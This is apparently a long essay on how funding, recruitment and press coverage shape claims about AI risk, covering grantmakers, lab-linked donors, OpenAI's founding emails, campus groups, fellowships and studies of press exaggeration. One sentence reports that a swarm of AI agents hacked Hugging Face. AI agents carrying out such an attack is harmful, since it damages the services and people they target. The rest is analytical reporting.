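One reason is that very few people make the decisions. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, puts the number of people making AI safety grants at 30 to 60 worldwide. If they hand out $1.85 billion this year, that is an average of $31 million to $62 million each. Hazell, a grantmaker himself, says that besides considering applications, they think up projects and recruit people to found new organisations. This is probably a good way to get neglected work done, but it lets a grantmaker's opinions shape an organisation before it is founded.

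The grantmakers' opinions also tend to be similar. One of them writes in *My grantmaking strategy for surviving superintelligence* that unaligned superintelligence would almost certainly cause an existential catastrophe, and so funds a narrow range of work that might delay or prevent it. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in the field gave a median chance of 25% that humanity will go extinct or permanently lose power by 2100. The median AI researcher in the AI Impacts survey gave 5% for a similar outcome from AI. A grantmaker who spends time mostly with people in the field could easily come to see 25% as moderate.

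Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) told applicants in *A Call for AI Safety Research* that AI systems "could be misaligned" and might harm people while pursuing goals that nobody gave them. Because this is only a possibility, someone who thinks it unlikely could still apply. But a researcher who mainly argues that the field worries too much would be applying to people who have built their careers on addressing that risk.

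AI safety policy work may have too few strategies. Leicht's *The Flood* describes a handful of AI safety advocacy groups in Washington with a narrow range of tactics and "every incentive to guard their turf". If a donor likes only one approach, groups with different ideas may never grow large enough to be noticed.

Most worryingly, organisations might withhold reassuring results. Suppose 20 teams test models for some dangerous behaviour and ten find it. If all ten alarming results are published but only five of the reassuring ones, readers will conclude that the behaviour turns up two-thirds of the time, even though every study is honest. Selective publication distorted the evidence from drug trials in a similar way. It is hard to point to a proven case in AI safety, but such cases would be hard to detect because the missing results are unpublished.

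### Paying for good news

There are several cases of AI safety money paying for results that make AI look less dangerous or less capable:

- In 2023 Open Philanthropy offered prizes for essays that might change its mind about AI, and gave out $225,000. One winner argued that AI systems are less than 1% likely to become deceptive by default. Another argued that AI trained to imitate humans is probably safe. Most of the six winning essays gave reasons to worry less.
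- The Forecasting Research Institute, with Open Philanthropy's support, ran a tournament in 2022 in which people with excellent forecasting records debated specialists. The forecasters' median chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, compared with 3% among the specialists.
- METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, found in 2025 that AI tools made 16 experienced programmers 19% slower on their own projects. The programmers had expected to be faster.
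- CAIS helped to create a test made of real freelance jobs in fields such as architecture and video game design. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*, the best AI agent in late 2025 could fully automate only 2.5% of them.

These examples rule out the simplest version of the charge, that donors pay only for bad news. The forecasting tournament is the strongest example, because it produced a much lower estimate of the risk its funder worries about, and the organisers published that estimate prominently.

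The other examples are weaker evidence than they look. The prizes were tiny compared with the funder's other spending on AI. The METR and CAIS results measured what AI could do at the time, and an organisation can report that today's models are weak while believing that next year's will be lethal. Test designers also have a reason to want low scores, because a test that models already pass is not much use.

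The good news may also be wrong. The tournament's forecasters gave AI only about a 2% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so in July 2025. This suggests that they underestimated how quickly AI would improve, though it doesn't refute their estimate of the risk of extinction.

Lower estimates of the risk may also deter donors less than critics assume. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient, told Smith that the organisation became interested in AI because "It's a low probability, but a really big outcome". A 1% chance of killing 8 billion people is 80 million deaths on average. A donor who reasons like this would fund AI safety whether the risk was 1% or 10%, so a grantee gains little by raising the estimate from 10% to 70%. Evidence that the risk is one in a million would threaten the grantee's funding much more, because that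 would be 8,000 deaths on average, and malaria kills far more people than that every year.

The fundraising incentive is therefore strongest at the lowest estimates of the danger. It gives organisations a reason to resist evidence that the danger is negligible, but it doesn't easily explain why some of their staff think we are almost certainly doomed.

### Which came first, the worry or the money?

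Defenders of these organisations point out that the warnings came before the money. Yudkowsky was writing about the danger in the early 2000s, when there was hardly any funding for such work and most AI researchers would have found the subject embarrassing. Berger recalls that when Coefficient showed an interest in AI safety about ten years ago, people asked, "Why would you care about that?"

As with the labs' leaders, this suggests that the founders were sincere, but it is weaker evidence that people who joined recently are. The field now has conferences, career advisers and more than a billion dollars a year, so people who joined in 2026 faced very different rewards from those who joined in 2006. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that donors have spent hundreds of millions of dollars over the past decade to get elite institutions to take existential risk seriously, and that safety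 groups now also pay online creators to reach the public.

Defenders also argue that many of the staff could earn far more at a frontier lab. This is clearly true of good technical researchers, so they are unlikely to be warning about AI to get rich. But the argument doesn't work for everyone, since a campaigner or a philosopher may have no offer from a lab to turn down. People also want things other than money, such as to be important, and it must be pleasant to believe that one's work might save the world.

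Coefficient's staff don't seem to have valued publicity more than other work. In *lukeprog's Quick takes*, Muehlhauser credits most of the concrete progress on worst-case AI risks to dozens of people working "mostly behind-the-scenes for years", and calls public argument a small part of what is needed. He was defending his employer's choices, but his comment is still some evidence that Coefficient wasn't trying to frighten as many people as possible.

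### When the money comes from AI companies

Critics have so far argued that donors' money makes safety organisations too pessimistic about AI. Some now worry that it will make them too friendly to the AI companies they are supposed to watch, because many donors own shares in those companies.

| Donor | Connection to a frontier lab |
|---|---|
| Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna | Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic |
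| Jaan Tallinn | led Anthropic's first large funding round, in 2021 |
| Sam Bankman-Fried, until 2022 | put about $500 million of FTX's money into Anthropic |
| OpenAI Foundation | owns a large stake in OpenAI |
| Anthropic's founders | have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth |

There are personal connections too. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, and joined the company himself in 2025.

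Berger told Smith that AI wealth might add "$40-ish billion" a year to American philanthropy. The figure covers all causes and comes from an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that the Anthropic and OpenAI listings would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. If the owners spent 10% of that a year, they would give $37 billion. Berger said he had "basically no idea" how much would come to Coefficient. If a twentieth of the new money went to AI safety, it would match everything donors are expected to give the field in 2026.

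The estimate also depends on share prices. Nine days after Anthropic's listing, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company's value had slipped from about $1.76 trillion to closer to $1 trillion. A fall of that size would shrink the gifts that nonprofits could expect from Anthropic's staff.

Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, concludes that independent scrutiny of AI labs is becoming "a derivative" of the labs' valuations, using Redwood Research as an example. Redwood, which studies how to keep AI systems under control, received $36 million from Coefficient in November 2025. After a swarm of AI agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two outside organisations to analyse the attack. Scrutiny may be heading the way Stan describes, but he overstates how far it has gone. Most of Coefficient's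 money so far has come from a fortune made at Facebook, and Redwood would keep its grant even if Anthropic's shares fell.

Bass (2026) claims that Good Ventures holds more than $7.7 billion in Anthropic shares and that METR is therefore "on Anthropic's payroll". The figure is unconfirmed, and even if it is right, a donor's investment in Anthropic doesn't mean that Anthropic pays METR. *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) makes the more modest complaint that groups which warn about AI have backing from Anthropic's allies. That is often true, and readers would be better off if the groups mentioned it.

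Holding AI shares makes sense as a hedge for safety donors, because if AI advances quickly, the shares go up just when the world most needs safety work. In the discussion under *These investors were Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried*, a donor who appears to be Tallinn describes his policy as roughly to "invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety". He also argues that leading AI founders would have no trouble finding the money elsewhere. But the policy means that the people who fund scrutiny of the labs get richer when the labs do well.

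*Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that Tallinn, an observer on Anthropic's board, is also the main funder of SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates labs on how they manage risk. An Anthropic researcher sits on SaferAI's advisory board and comments on its rating methods, and SaferAI publishes no policy on conflicts of interest. But its ratings include three downgrades, which suggests that it isn't simply favouring the labs. The article rightly objects to the arrangement regardless of the results, because readers can't check what the ratings would have been with a different funder.

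Some organisations refuse certain donors for this reason. *We need unhobbled donors* notes that METR can't take money from the OpenAI Foundation, and argues that donors with no ties to the labs are especially valuable to watchdogs. But a rule against taking a company's money doesn't cover gifts from a former employee who recently sold her shares, and a rule that did would be difficult to write. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose* asks what will happen if gifts from an AI company's staff become the main funding for the groups that oversee that company.

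Many of Anthropic's staff are frightened of AI and would happily fund warnings about it, but they would probably be less keen to fund groups that say Anthropic is making things worse. A nonprofit that wants their donations therefore has a reason to call AI extremely dangerous and Anthropic comparatively responsible. It might also prefer technical research, which the labs can use, to campaigns for a ban.

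### The MisAnthropic Statement

CAIS criticised Anthropic publicly on 18 November 2026, the day before the company's shares began trading. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while it "races to build it first", and of using its reputation for safety to court investors and staff while weakening its safety pledges. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

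Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reports that the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) organised the statement. CAIS's press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), describes CAIS only as having "joined" a coalition, though the statement's contact addresses all belong to CAIS.

The signatories are a strange mixture, including Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Dietterich, who distrusts safety organisations' incentives, also signed this attack by one such organisation on the lab most closely associated with them.

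The split extends beyond CAIS. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely "to get everyone killed". An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company wants to show that a lab can build AI carefully and succeed commercially, so that labs compete on safety.

Open Philanthropy gave the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) more than $10 million in 2022 and 2023, and Anthropic's new millionaires are about to become some of the largest donors in AI safety. Yet CAIS insulted Anthropic just before the biggest day in the company's history, which was unlikely to attract their donations. This is hard to explain if AI wealth has already bought the field's loyalty.

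People connected to the statement have other interests, though. Dan Hendrycks, who runs CAIS, has advised xAI, one of Anthropic's rivals, for a salary of one dollar. Igor Babuschkin, who signed, co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company. Thomas Wolf's company, Hugging Face, distributes open models that compete with Anthropic's closed ones. An attack on Anthropic could also appeal to donors who dislike the labs, and there are enough such donors to support several organisations.

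Nobody on the published list gives Redwood or METR as an affiliation. That may mean very little, since organisations that investigate labs have good reasons not to sign petitions against them. But silence would be hardest to interpret from the groups that most need the labs' cooperation and donations from lab staff. It would be more informative to compare how safety organisations rate Anthropic and its rivals before and after the new money arrives, ideally starting now.

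## Recruiting students and researchers

A lab or nonprofit with enough money can still fail to hire the people it wants. Good AI researchers are scarce and can usually choose between several well-paid jobs, and many care about what their work is for. An employer that convinces them its work could decide humanity's future can hire them for less, or hire people who wouldn't have come for the salary. It therefore has a reason to emphasise the stakes even when it isn't seeking donations.

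Recruits are also a different audience from donors. An experienced researcher can check many technical claims herself, and after joining she will see whether her employer was sincere about the rest. A student choosing a first career has much less knowledge and experience with which to judge these claims, so exaggeration is more likely to persuade students.

### What a mission was worth to OpenAI

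The clearest written evidence comes from the founding of OpenAI, which started as a nonprofit in December 2015. Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, later sued OpenAI, and the lawsuit and OpenAI's response to it made the founders' messages public. *OpenAI Email Archives* collects them.

In November 2015 Greg Brockman, another co-founder, sent Musk a draft of OpenAI's launch announcement and wrote that it should appeal to the research community, "or at least the subset we want to hire". Musk wanted a version for the general public and a longer one for recruits. In December he told Sam Altman, now its chief executive, that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent". In his draft, Musk admitted that the pay was low and said he hoped the best people would care more about the goal.

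By February 2016 OpenAI was offering new staff a salary of $175,000 and a bonus of about $125,000, but one candidate was earning $800,000 a year at Facebook, much of it in shares. He would have lost about $500,000 a year by moving, which made sense only if OpenAI's mission and other attractions were worth more than that to him. Brockman asked whether to tell the candidate to join only if he was excited enough to take the cut. Musk told Brockman to offer more.

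Low pay would have screened out people who didn't believe in OpenAI's mission, leaving the company with staff who found its claims unusually convincing.

The founders' clearest exaggeration was about money. According to OpenAI (2024), Brockman and Altman had planned to raise $100 million. Musk thought this would sound "hopeless" next to what Google and Facebook were spending, so he proposed announcing $1 billion and promised to cover whatever others didn't give. The nonprofit eventually raised less than $45 million from him and more than $90 million from other donors. Musk may have meant his promise, but a recruit who thought OpenAI already had $1 billion would have been mistaken.

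### Sutskever's email

An exhibit from the 2026 trial, reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026), shows that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, emailed Musk on 2 January 2016 to criticise OpenAI's plan to share its work. Hassabis warned that publishing AI for anyone to use would not solve the safety problem and might increase the danger. He was also competing with OpenAI for researchers, and three weeks earlier Altman had heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to everyone OpenAI had hired.

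Musk forwarded the email to his colleagues. Ilya Sutskever, who became OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the worry was about a "hard takeoff", in which AI becomes vastly more capable very quickly. If that happened and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help anyone unscrupulous who had enough computers. He thought OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "Open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from the results, and that it was fine not to share the science. In brackets, he added that sharing everything was still "the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term for recruitment purposes".

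Musk answered "Yup".

Researchers generally like to publish, so a lab that lets them is a more attractive place to work. The email shows that Sutskever valued openness partly for this reason, while Musk and Altman were praising it in interviews as good for the world. It doesn't show that recruitment was the only reason, or that anyone disbelieved the reasons given publicly. OpenAI's leaders were also willing to say that openness might end. In March 2016 Brockman drafted an answer for a Wired fact-checker. The draft didn't mention recruitment, but said that it might later be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately.

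The incentive in this case favoured reassurance. Brockman also wrote in his draft that if many AI systems had similar abilities, they could restrain any one bad actor. A lab that wanted to attract researchers by publishing its work had a reason to believe this and to play down Hassabis's warning.

OpenAI published the email in March 2024 to defend itself against Musk's lawsuit. It wanted to show that Musk had long accepted that the mission didn't require giving the technology away. The main text of OpenAI's post cuts off the quotation just before the remark about recruitment, but the emails released with the post include it, and VentureBeat's *5 revealing details from OpenAI's emails with Elon Musk* quoted it. The jury sided with OpenAI, whose lawyers had argued that Musk sued too late, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). We can't learn much about recruitment from the verdict. The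 public emails are also a selective sample of what the founders wrote, because both sides were choosing documents to win a case.

### Campus groups

The best-known account of student recruitment is a Washington Post article, which the Anchorage Daily News reprinted as *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023). It reported that about 20 campuses in the United States and Europe had AI safety groups. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, had spent nearly half a billion dollars preparing people to work on AI safety. Its new fellowship paid student leaders as much as $80,000 a year. It also offered up to $100,000 towards their groups' expenses and $14,500 towards health insurance.

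Gabriel Mukobi, who organised the group at Stanford, emailed students about a seminar that counted for course credit. He wrote that AI that shared human values could bring "an amazing world free from diseases, poverty, and suffering", while failure could mean extinction or permanent disempowerment. He offered free bubble tea to anyone who came to the introduction. About 100 students had completed the group's discussion courses by summer 2023.

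Mukobi wrote only that extinction could happen, and the median AI researcher surveyed that year gave extinction or something similar a 5% chance, so his email wasn't clearly an exaggeration. A later email was more slanted, since all the reading it gave students came from one side. It said that "everyone" was starting to notice the consequences of AI, which students presumably didn't take literally, and linked each word to a different article, video or post warning about the danger.

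His plan for the group is more troubling. He proposed to "funnel" the most promising students towards AI safety work, and to "avoid targeted outreach to unaligned AI professors" because some people thought the field disreputable. This would have protected the group's reputation but kept away some of the people best able to correct its mistakes. Paul Edwards, a Stanford fellow who helped to teach a class on human extinction, similarly complained that the online forums where students read and discussed research cut out the academic world. But Edwards saw climate change as a bigger threat than rogue AI, so students in that class had at least one sceptical teacher.

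Mukobi told the Post that he understood why some people found the movement cultish. He had found the theory hard to believe at first and had been more concerned about animal welfare, but AI's rapid progress by 2022 made the warnings seem more plausible to him. A spokesperson for Open Philanthropy said the risks had not been getting enough attention, partly because people considered them speculative. In the forum discussion *Washington Post article about EA university groups*, an employee said Open Philanthropy hoped today's students would become "tomorrow's researchers, governance experts, and advocates for safer systems".

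The donor's defence is reasonable if the danger is real, but it doesn't address the complaint about one-sided teaching. A student leader paid $80,000 a year would find it awkward to conclude, after a term's reading, that the risk was negligible.

### Career advice and fellowships

Students who want to do good with their careers often turn to the nonprofit 80,000 Hours for advice. In April 2025 it decided to focus on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. Its announcement, *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), still says that not everyone should work on AI, but adds that the organization will do little or no research into careers in unrelated causes. Students may therefore find the AI options better researched, whatever they were originally interested in.

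Its advice can be more cautious than that focus suggests. In a May 2026 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi for the organisation's podcast, co-founder Benjamin Todd described three scenarios, ranging from AGI by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades, and said that not everyone needed to bet on the shortest timeline. He would probably have left out the plateau if he only wanted to frighten people into applying.

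80,000 Hours also sets targets for its advisors and for clicks on its job board, and openly reports when it misses them, as in its *Half-year update* for late 2025. These targets are useful for running a careers service, but they don't measure whether the people who clicked had an accurate idea of the risk.

The next step is often a fellowship. MATS, a nonprofit that trains AI safety researchers, has supported more than 500 of them since late 2021. MATS says its autumn 2026 programme lasts ten weeks and pays fellows $5,000 a month, plus $8,000 a month for computing. It also covers housing, meals and travel. More than 80% of fellows then get an extension of six to twelve months at $7,680 a month, MATS reports. The call for applications also makes a claim about AI danger, that few problems in the world are as urgent, or as short of skilled people, as making powerful AI less risky.

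The frontier labs now run similar programmes. OpenAI (2026) announced a safety fellowship for outside researchers in April, and more than 200 people have been through the one Anthropic started in early 2025.

### How Anthropic varies its pitch

Anthropic tells potential applicants different things depending on whom it wants to recruit. USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026), a notice for the company's main fellowship, calls for good programmers with an interest in "reducing the potentially catastrophic consequences of advanced AI systems" and doesn't require a doctorate or machine learning experience.

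Philosophers, lawyers and economists get a more hopeful message. Anthropic's *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow* advertisement barely mentions catastrophe. It says that AI, if developed safely, can become "a real partner" on hard questions, and asks for people who are excited about that prospect.

Anthropic wanted professors, company founders and senior engineers for its Residency, which closed to applications on 22 November 2026. It appealed to them as people who had led ambitious work and now wanted to make AI "safe and beneficial for all of humanity". Residents stay for six weeks to six months, and the shortest placement pays about $40,000 to $58,000.

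| Programme | For whom | Pay | Roughly, per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, autumn 2026 | new AI safety researchers | $5,000 a month, with free housing and meals | $5,000 |
| Open Philanthropy's university fellowship, 2023 | leaders of student groups | up to $80,000 a year | up to $6,700 |
| Anthropic Fellows, 2026 | engineers and researchers | $3,850 a week | $16,700 |
| Anthropic's Conceptual Reasoning fellowship | experts in philosophy, law, economics and similar fields | $100,000–167,000 for four months | $25,000–42,000 |
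| Anthropic Residency, 2026 | senior technical people from other fields | $350,000–500,000 a year | $29,000–42,000 |

The weekly pay Anthropic reports for its fellows is more than three times what MATS pays in cash, so a nonprofit competing for the same person has to rely more on the mission. Lab salaries therefore strengthen nonprofits' incentive to emphasise danger.

Anthropic's different advertisements are consistent with each other, because AI could be both a wonderful research partner and a catastrophe. But an applicant who read only one of them would get a one-sided impression of what the company thinks.

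### Why Joe Carlsmith joined

Some people who are frightened of AI still join companies that build it. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had worked on AI risk at Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic in November 2025. He explained his decision in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025).

He wrote that the technology has a "double-digit" percentage chance of destroying humanity's entire future, and a serious chance of doing so through Anthropic itself. He thought no company had an adequate plan for building superintelligent AI safely, and that a wiser world would not let any of them try.

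He joined Anthropic anyway, mainly to help write the document that describes how its Claude models should behave. He thought he was unusually well suited to this, and he wanted to see firsthand a process he had studied from a distance. He expected the world to be worse off without Anthropic, though he wasn't sure. He added that his work there could do good even if the company did harm.

Carlsmith took the usual objections to joining Anthropic seriously. He conceded that the company already employs a worrying share of the people who care about AI safety, and that he was making this worse. He negotiated the right to publish without approval, except when writing about his work there. He also planned to manage his finances so that he could comfortably leave or see the company's shares fall.

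One commenter thought the essay read like a complete justification for not taking the job, and suspected that Carlsmith was rationalising. Another replied that he weighed the same arguments differently. Outsiders can't easily tell who is right, but Carlsmith had his fears before Anthropic paid him, and they seem to have been part of why the job appealed to him. If the risk is large and someone is going to build the technology, helping to make it safer looks more important. Warnings of danger can therefore attract worried people to such jobs, even though one might expect the warnings to deter them.

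Carlsmith also recorded his views before starting the job, which makes it easier to check whether the job changes them. He said he was more worried about AI escaping control than the typical person at Anthropic. If he sounds much calmer in five years, readers can ask what he has learned that justifies the change.

### Do recruiters change minds or find people who agree?

Recruiters could fill a field with worried people without exaggerating, as in the earlier calculation where honest researchers sorted themselves into different jobs. MATS reports that about 80% of its alumni work in AI safety or security. This is less remarkable than it would be if the programme admitted programmers at random, because its applicants already want to do this work.

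Mukobi arrived at university caring about something else, so his story suggests that some persuasion happens, but it doesn't show that anyone misled him. He attributes his change of mind to AI progress as well as the people he met, and many people who had no contact with student groups also became more worried about AI in those years.

A programme with more good applicants than places could separate the two explanations. It could ask all applicants for their estimate of the risk, choose at random among those who were about equally qualified, and ask everyone again two years later. If estimates rose much more among those admitted than among those randomly turned down, the programme or the jobs it led to had probably changed their minds. They might still have changed their minds because they learned something true, so it would help to include questions whose answers could be checked within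 the two years.

The OpenAI emails are better evidence about motive, but they come from a handful of founders at one lab. They show most clearly that the founders wrote with recruits in mind, and they don't show the founders inventing a danger they didn't believe in. In private, Altman first approached Musk by asking whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and Musk wrote that DeepMind's progress was causing him "extreme mental stress".

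### Recruiting by sounding hopeful

The opening that Musk and Altman drafted for recruits was much more cheerful than those private emails. They wrote about benefiting humanity and keeping AI from being concentrated in a few hands, and didn't mention catastrophe. The published announcement did acknowledge further down that AI could do great damage. Still, if wanting to hire people affected the opening at all, it probably made the founders sound less afraid than they were.

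Recruiters have obvious reasons to soften a warning. People who hear that a company's product might kill everyone may decide to work elsewhere, or may stop listening if they find the idea ridiculous. In his first email to Stanford students, Mukobi omitted any mention of effective altruism, the philanthropic movement behind much of the field's early funding. The Global Challenges Project, which runs free workshops for students on existential risk, told visitors to its website that they were right to be sceptical.

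Impressive results also attract recruits. In February 2016 Musk wanted OpenAI to achieve something significant within six to nine months, so that "key talent around the world" would "sit up and take notice". A lab that needs results to attract talent has a reason to announce them early and describe them generously.

University professors have a similar reason to exaggerate what their research will achieve. They need doctoral students, but they can't match a lab's pay and they require a commitment of several years. A supervisor who says her method will probably fail may lose a student to a colleague who says his will transform medicine, and the student may need three years to find out who was right. This is an inference from incentives, and finding out how often supervisors exaggerate would require comparing what they tell applicants with what they tell colleagues.

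## News coverage and the reward for strong statements

Press coverage helps researchers find donors, recruits and investors. A claim usually passes through several people before it reaches the public, including a press officer, a reporter and the editor who writes the headline, and any of them can make it sound stronger.

### From paper to press release to headline

Medical news is the best place to see who makes the claims stronger, because the story can usually be compared with a published paper. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) examined 462 press releases on health research that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, along with the original papers and 668 news stories. They counted a release or story as exaggerated if its claims went further than the paper's.

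Suppose a study finds that people who drink wine get more cancer. The paper says that wine "is associated with" cancer, because wine drinkers might also smoke more. The press release says that wine "might increase" the risk, and the headline says that wine increases it. The press officer turned a correlation into a possible cause, and the newspaper then removed the "might".

Sumner and colleagues also looked for advice that was more direct than the paper's, and for claims about humans when the study had used animals or cells. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019), in *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, repeated the analysis with 348 releases from the same universities in 2014 and 2015. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for exaggerated releases and the second is for the rest.

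| Kind of exaggeration | Releases that exaggerated | News stories that exaggerated | Releases that got any coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice, 2011 | 40% | 58% v 17% | 59% v 52% |
| Cause from correlation, 2011 | 33% | 81% v 18% | 57% v 50% |
| Animals to humans, 2011 | 36% | 86% v 10% | 50% v 43% |
| Advice, 2014–15 | 51% | 49% v 60% | 57% v 45% |
| Cause from correlation, 2014–15 | 27% | 82% v 16% | 57% v 56% |
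| Animals to humans, 2014–15 | 21% | 72% v 9% | 44% v 35% |

In 2011, 81% of news stories overstated a cause if the press release had done so, compared with 18% if it hadn't, which makes overstatement about four and a half times as likely. (Sumner and colleagues give an odds ratio of 20, which is larger because it compares odds rather than percentages.) When Bratton and colleagues repeated the study, the link for advice disappeared, but the other two held up well. They suspect that their definition of exaggeration was at fault for the advice result, since it counted a sensible reminder not to eat too much chocolate as exaggeration if the paper hadn't included one.

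Copying is the most likely explanation for much of the exaggeration in the news, because reporters plainly read press releases. But this evidence doesn't prove it, since some findings may tempt press officers and reporters alike to exaggerate. Researchers share the blame with the press office because, as Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2016) point out in *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News*, scientists approve these releases.

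### Does exaggeration bring more coverage?

Neither study found a clear gain in coverage from exaggerating, but the samples were too small to rule out a gain of 20 percentage points. Exaggerated releases were slightly more likely to get coverage in all six comparisons, by 1 to 12 points. Bratton and colleagues also mention a Dutch study of 129 releases in which the exaggerated ones were 1.5 times as likely to make the news. A small benefit seems more likely than none, though it is probably smaller than many press officers imagine.

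*Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019) reports a randomised trial of 312 press releases, which nine press offices sent to the researchers before issuing them. For one group of releases, the researchers suggested wording that matched the strength of the evidence. For a second group, they suggested adding a sentence on whether the study could show cause and effect. A third group got both suggestions, and the rest got a trivial edit, such as "drink" for "beverage".

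Headlines matched the evidence 56% of the time when the researchers had suggested better wording for the press release and 52% when they had not. Either way, 55% of the releases made the news.

The trial was a weak test, so it offers cautious researchers only limited reassurance. The press offices rejected many of the suggestions and had already become more careful on their own. Among releases on observational studies, 76% of headlines were suitably cautious with the suggestions and 70% without them, so journalists in the two groups were reading similar releases.

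Adams and colleagues also compared press releases by their final wording. Releases with an explicit caveat about cause and effect got more coverage than those without (66% against 52%), and a fifth of the resulting stories repeated the caveat. This comparison wasn't randomized, and better studies may attract both careful press officers and more reporters. Still, the result makes it hard to believe that a caveat prevents coverage.

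Publicly exposing overstatement may have reduced it more than editing did. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020), in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, found that press releases overstated causal claims less often after the 2014 study appeared.

The same check would be harder to run on a frontier lab. The lab often writes the technical report, the blog post and the chief executive's remarks itself, and outside reviewers may never have examined the report, so agreement among the three shows only that the company is consistent.

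### What the press has written about AI

*An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, 2018) examined eight months of AI coverage in six British news outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles were about companies' new products, announcements and initiatives, and 12% mentioned Elon Musk (Reuters Institute, *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*). A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities (Reuters Institute, *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*). At that time, the press mostly amplified promises about what AI could do.

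Newspaper articles about AI tend to be more favourable when the people quoted have a stake in the product. In *Disappointment or hype*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) coded 208 articles from The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal, published in the year to June 2022. They found that 71% of articles were mainly positive when everyone quoted had a stake in the AI product under discussion, compared with 12% when nobody quoted did. Some of this gap must come from the subject, since a story about a new product will naturally quote its maker and describe its uses. University researchers counted as having a stake if they were describing their own system, and they tended to be positive too.

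News coverage of AI became more negative after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) had two people classify 400 sentences that mentioned danger, half from before the launch and half from after. AI was the source of the danger in about a third of the earlier sentences and two-thirds of the later ones. The rise seems to have come mainly from worries about particular uses, such as fraud, rather than fear of extinction.

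Newer studies also suggest that the press focuses less on extinction than critics claim. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) used a language model to sort 12,385 articles that reported harms from AI, published in six countries between 2022 and 2024. In the United States, 37% covered social, economic or environmental harms and 31% covered malicious use. Only 20% covered safety failures, a category that includes unreliable chatbots as well as loss of control. Within this category, right-leaning American outlets tended to write about extinction, and left-leaning ones about systems that don't work properly. Another study, *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), found that existential risk made up at most 9% of any region's coverage of AI risks.

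American and Canadian newspapers cover AI more negatively than newspapers elsewhere, but they also cover most other subjects more negatively. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) compared 12,924 articles from North America, China, India and the Middle East, again using language models to classify them. About 33% of North American articles on AI were negative, compared with 13–15% in the other regions. North American articles on other subjects were negative even more often, at 41%.

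Both of those datasets stop in the autumn of 2024, so they miss the extinction stories of September 2026. The data for 2025 are narrower. The Constructive Institute's *AI in Danish Business Media Coverage in 2025* (2026) classed 47% of 498 Danish articles on companies' use of AI as positive. Carma's *OpenAI owns the AI conversation and Anthropic’s ‘good guy’ play isn’t changing that* reports that, in 12,000 articles from around the world, OpenAI received 22% of the coverage of AI companies and Anthropic 4%, although Anthropic presents itself as the company that worries about safety. OpenAI had the more famous product, so this isn't a clean test, but talking about danger evidently didn't make Anthropic the most covered AI company that year.

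News coverage can also convey a claim that nobody states strongly. João Magalhães and Rik Smit studied newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil and found less hype than people often assume, according to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*. But all three newspapers treated the spread of AI as inevitable. Magalhães argues that this serves the big technology companies, because readers hear little from people who think we could refuse AI.

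### Who gets quoted

Suppose a reporter phones ten researchers and asks how likely AI is to kill everyone. Eight say between 1% and 10%, depending on what companies and governments do, and spend several minutes explaining why. Another says 50%, and the last says the idea is nonsense. The reporter has room to quote two people and chooses the last two.

None of the ten exaggerated, and the reporter quoted both accurately. But readers will think the field consists of people who expect disaster and people who laugh at the idea. The reporter will probably also call those two first next time, because they were easy to quote.

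In 2026, the press quoted Evan Hubinger, Geoffrey Hinton and Marcus Williams putting the risk at 10% or more and Jensen Huang putting it at 0%, while the median in the AI Impacts survey was 5%. The press's preference for strong statements may not be the only reason for the gap, because people who work at frontier labs may be more worried than the average researcher.

Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an essay for a British campaign called Pull the Plug, complains that journalists "parrot the round numbers and seldom ask for evidence". The complaint about evidence is stronger than the one about round numbers, which are often the honest choice because nobody could justify saying 11.3%. It would help more if reporters asked what the number depends on and what would change the speaker's mind.

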